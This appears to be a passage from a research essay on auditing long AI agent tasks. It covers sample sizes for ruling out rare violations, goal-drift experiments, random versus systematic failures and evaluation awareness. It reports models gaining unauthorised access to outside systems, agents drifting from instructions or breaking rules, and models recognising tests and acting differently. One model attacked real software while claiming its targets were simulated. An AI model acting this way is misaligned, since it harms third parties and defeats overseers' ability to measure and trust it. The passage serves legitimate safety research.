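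A reviewer who rates each answer separately finds nothing wrong. Measured by advantage, the first two answers lose nothing and the third accounts for the whole loss, because an expert who took over after turn 25 would refuse to give the third detail. The guarantee therefore covers this case, but only if whoever scores turn 40 knows what the agent said at turns 10 and 25. If the software has cut those turns from the history, or three separate agents gave the three answers, the score won't reflect the harm.

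An objective that sums rewards over turns can still account for harm from a combination of turns, because a score for the whole trajectory can count as a reward on the last turn. Shani and colleagues prove a version of the lemma that doesn't need a numerical reward, for agents that raters judge only by comparing finished conversations. But some objectives depend on many trajectories at once. For example, a loan agent might approve 60% of applicants from one group and 40% of equally qualified applicants from another. Each refusal could be defensible on its own, and no score for a single application would reveal the discrimination.

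Other harm appears only after the task ends. A repair agent could make the hidden tests pass by replacing the date library with an old version of another package. Suppose attackers later exploit a security hole in that version in 4% of cases, and each attack does harm equal to the value of five successful repairs. The expected loss is then 0.2 times the value of a successful repair. If scoring stops when the tests pass, the measured loss is zero, and reducing ε does not change that. The developer has to wait for the later outcomes or train a model to predict them, in which case the prediction errors add to b.

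A single irreversible act can use up the whole allowance. Suppose deleting a customer's database does 100 times as much harm as a successful task does good. Foster and colleagues' recoverability parameter is then about 100, and one deletion per 100,000 turns adds 0.001 to the average loss per turn. The guarantee still holds, but the average is hard to measure. A reviewer who checks 10,000 turns has about a 90% chance of seeing no deletions, and would then estimate this part of the loss as zero.

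### Violations that should almost never happen

For acts like this, a developer may care less about average reward than about the chance that a task contains any violation. Over 200 turns, that chance is at most the sum of the chances on each turn, whether or not the turns are independent. To keep the sum below 1%, the average chance per turn must be below 0.005%.

Suppose reviewers check n independent turns and find no violations. They can rule out a violation rate of p with 95% confidence if (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05, which takes about 3/p turns. For a rate of 0.005% per turn, or about 1% per 200-turn trajectory, that is about 60,000 clean turns, or 300 clean trajectories. Ruling out the same 1% rate by judging whole trajectories also takes about 3/0.01 = 300 trajectories. Checking turn by turn doesn't reduce the number of trajectories reviewers need, and the same is true at other lengths.

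| Turns per task | Highest average chance per turn | Clean turns needed | Clean trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 15,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 300 |
| 200 | 0.005% | 60,000 | 300 |
| 400 | 0.0025% | 120,000 | 300 |

The calculation by turns is also less reliable, because the turns of one trajectory share a history and violations may cluster. The calculation by trajectories requires independence only between trajectories. Both assume that reviewers notice every violation. If reviewers notice only 80% of the trajectories that contain one, they need 375 clean trajectories to support the same 1% limit. If they notice every violation and find exactly one, they need about 474 trajectories in total.

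Real searches for rare violations can be far larger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that also had internet access but had been left out of the scan. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This review found no other cases as serious. Four in 481 million isn't a violation rate, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access and so probably gave the model no opportunity for a violation.

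Checking individual turns can save work if a developer can rely on structure that the turns share. Suppose only commands that delete files can cause the violation, a program can recognise every such command, and each 200-turn task contains four of them. Each deletion can then have a 0.25% chance of being a violation, and showing this takes 1,200 clean deletions. Reviewers read 1,200 turns instead of 60,000, but the agent still has to complete 300 tasks to produce them.

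The saving is larger if the risk depends only on the command and the file, not on the rest of the history. The developer could then put the agent in 1,200 short situations where it might delete something, instead of running long tasks. This is a strong assumption for a language-model agent, because it requires the agent to behave the same way at turn 150 as at turn 10.

### Goal drift

Several experiments have tested for goal drift, in which an agent moves away from its instructions during a long task. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The agent was told to pursue either high profits or low emissions, and the stocks that served one goal worked against the other. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received news stories and emails that pushed it towards the competing goal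 but contained no instruction to switch. The drift score was the drop in the share of money the agent put into stocks that served its assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. A drop from 80% to 60%, for example, gave a score of 0.2.

When the goal was stated plainly, scores averaged over 20 runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Drift fell significantly for all four models when the instructions stressed that the stated goal was the agent's only goal.

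In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the competing goal for up to 64 quarters and then switch back. Drift increased with the length of this phase, but differed greatly between models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

Text length doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a filler message of the same length, drift was much lower on nearly every measure. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless sentences, drift grew with the number of those replies. They suggest that agents continue the pattern of their own past behaviour, much as the models in Sinha and colleagues' addition task made more mistakes after seeing earlier ones. But most of the correlations behind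 this explanation weren't statistically significant.

Newer models drift much less under this kind of pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with ten runs per condition and a strongly worded goal. Models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when the same models took over after a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the goal, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

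This is a practical example of the condition about histories. A developer who measured Qwen3-235B's behavior only on its own 30-step histories would have found almost no error, and could not have used that result to predict its behavior after a handover.

The drift scores may exaggerate how badly the models behaved after taking over. Menon and colleagues scored the whole portfolio, so stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought counted as drift until the new model sold them. In the version with a temporary goal, many models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old stocks, which Menon and colleagues still count as drift because the instructions required the agent to use its entire budget. All the handovers in the version with pressure started from a single GPT-4o mini run. An experiment in a simulated emergency room also suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

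The clearest rise in rule-breaking within a task comes from coding agents. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 12 programming requests in random order and a rule to follow throughout. In one setting, the rule was to save time by relying on a stored login check instead of checking again before sensitive operations. The code contained comments for or against such rules. When the comments favored more security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule increasingly often, and by step 9 it did so in 100% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke it, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one of ten runs.

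Checking only the first few steps would have badly underestimated GPT-5 mini's violation rate. If the rate had risen steadily from zero on step 1 to 100% on step 9, the agent would have broken the rule about 1.9 times in the first 6 steps and 7.5 times in all 12. Doubling the number of steps would have quadrupled the violations, so the error compounds.

Because the requests came in random order, the drift can't be explained by later requests being harder. It could still come from the longer history, the growing number of comments the agent had read, or both. The agent also broke the rule to be more secure, and it rarely drifted when the rule itself required security. With at most ten runs per step, an observed rate of 100% is compatible with a true rate of about 75%. Saebo and colleagues add that their codebases were small and their rules somewhat contrived.

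These experiments all tested obedience to a goal in the prompt. None of them varied the reward used in training, so they can't show whether errors in a learned reward make drift worse.

### Systematic and random failures

An agent can fail on a long task because it consistently pursues the wrong thing or because its behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is. They generally ran a model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

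error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

The measurements on SWE-bench coding tasks record which unit tests each attempt passed. If attempts pass a test with probability q, the error on that test is 1 − q, the bias² is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q), so the incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is q. Across many tests, incoherence is roughly the chance that a new attempt would pass a test that an earlier attempt failed. A value near 0 means that the agent keeps failing the same tests.

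In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. Longer attempts usually come from harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. On science questions and coding tasks, the longer half was more incoherent, although its average score was about the same.

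The effect of model size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, but the second trend was noisy. In an artificial task, small transformers learned to imitate an optimization algorithm step by step. Their incoherence rose as they took more steps, and bias fell faster than variance as the transformers got larger.

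Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that the paper's measure of incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the error is. A model with a tiny error could be almost entirely "incoherent", and a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would be perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that the paper overstates the link between incoherence and model size, though not the link with length. In the comments, a co-author agreed that the link with size is complex but called the link with length extremely robust.

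That link has other possible explanations. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that on many questions a long chain of reasoning can justify more of the answers than a short one. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure that need different remedies.

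Incoherence is measured by comparing separate attempts, which is its most important limitation for the question of compounding. A coauthor of the paper acknowledged in the comments on RobertM's post that they hadn't studied whether errors within one transcript are correlated. An agent could make one random mistake at turn 5 and then follow it consistently for the next 45 turns. Separate attempts would vary a great deal, but the errors within that trajectory would be closely linked.

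The results are also less reassuring about learned rewards than about other causes of failure. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the agent departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developer intended. They believe their tasks had little of the second kind, and worry that it would dominate where the training objective is poor. For example, an agent whose reward model scores confident closing messages too highly would probably write them in every attempt.

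Random failures are easier to reduce than systematic ones, at least on questions with a single answer. Averaging several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this because, as Hägele and colleagues point out, it usually can't return to the starting state and try again.

The distinction also affects audits of rare violations. Suppose an agent's overall violation rate is 1%, and reviewers run 30 tasks ten times each. If every attempt at every task has a 1% chance of a violation, there is a 5% chance that the reviewers see none in the 300 attempts. If the agent instead always commits the violation on one kind of task that makes up 1% of its work, there is a 74% chance that they see none, because none of the 30 tasks is of that kind. To be as likely to catch the systematic violation as the random one,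 the reviewers would need 300 different tasks, drawn at random from the work the agent will do.

### Agents that suspect a test

Even a well-chosen sample of tasks may mislead if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), cites a finding from this work that in 96% of episodes in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

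If the same share applied to an audit of 300 clean trajectories, only 12 would be free of suspicion, and those 12 could rule out only a violation rate above about 22%. Collecting 300 clean trajectories without suspicion would take about 7,500 in total. This calculation is pessimistic, since an agent that considers whether it is being tested may still act as it would in ordinary use.

It is less clear how often an agent's suspicion that it is being tested changes what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found evidence in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The evidence came from a judge's scores of the model's internal activity. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

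Counting how often a model mentions a test can miss cases where it recognises the test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an AISI comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned them unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who discarded only the trajectories with an explicit mention would keep many in which the agent could tell it was in a test.

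Models that suspect they are being tested often behave more safely, in which case clean audits would understate the risk in real use, but suspicion can also go with worse behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.
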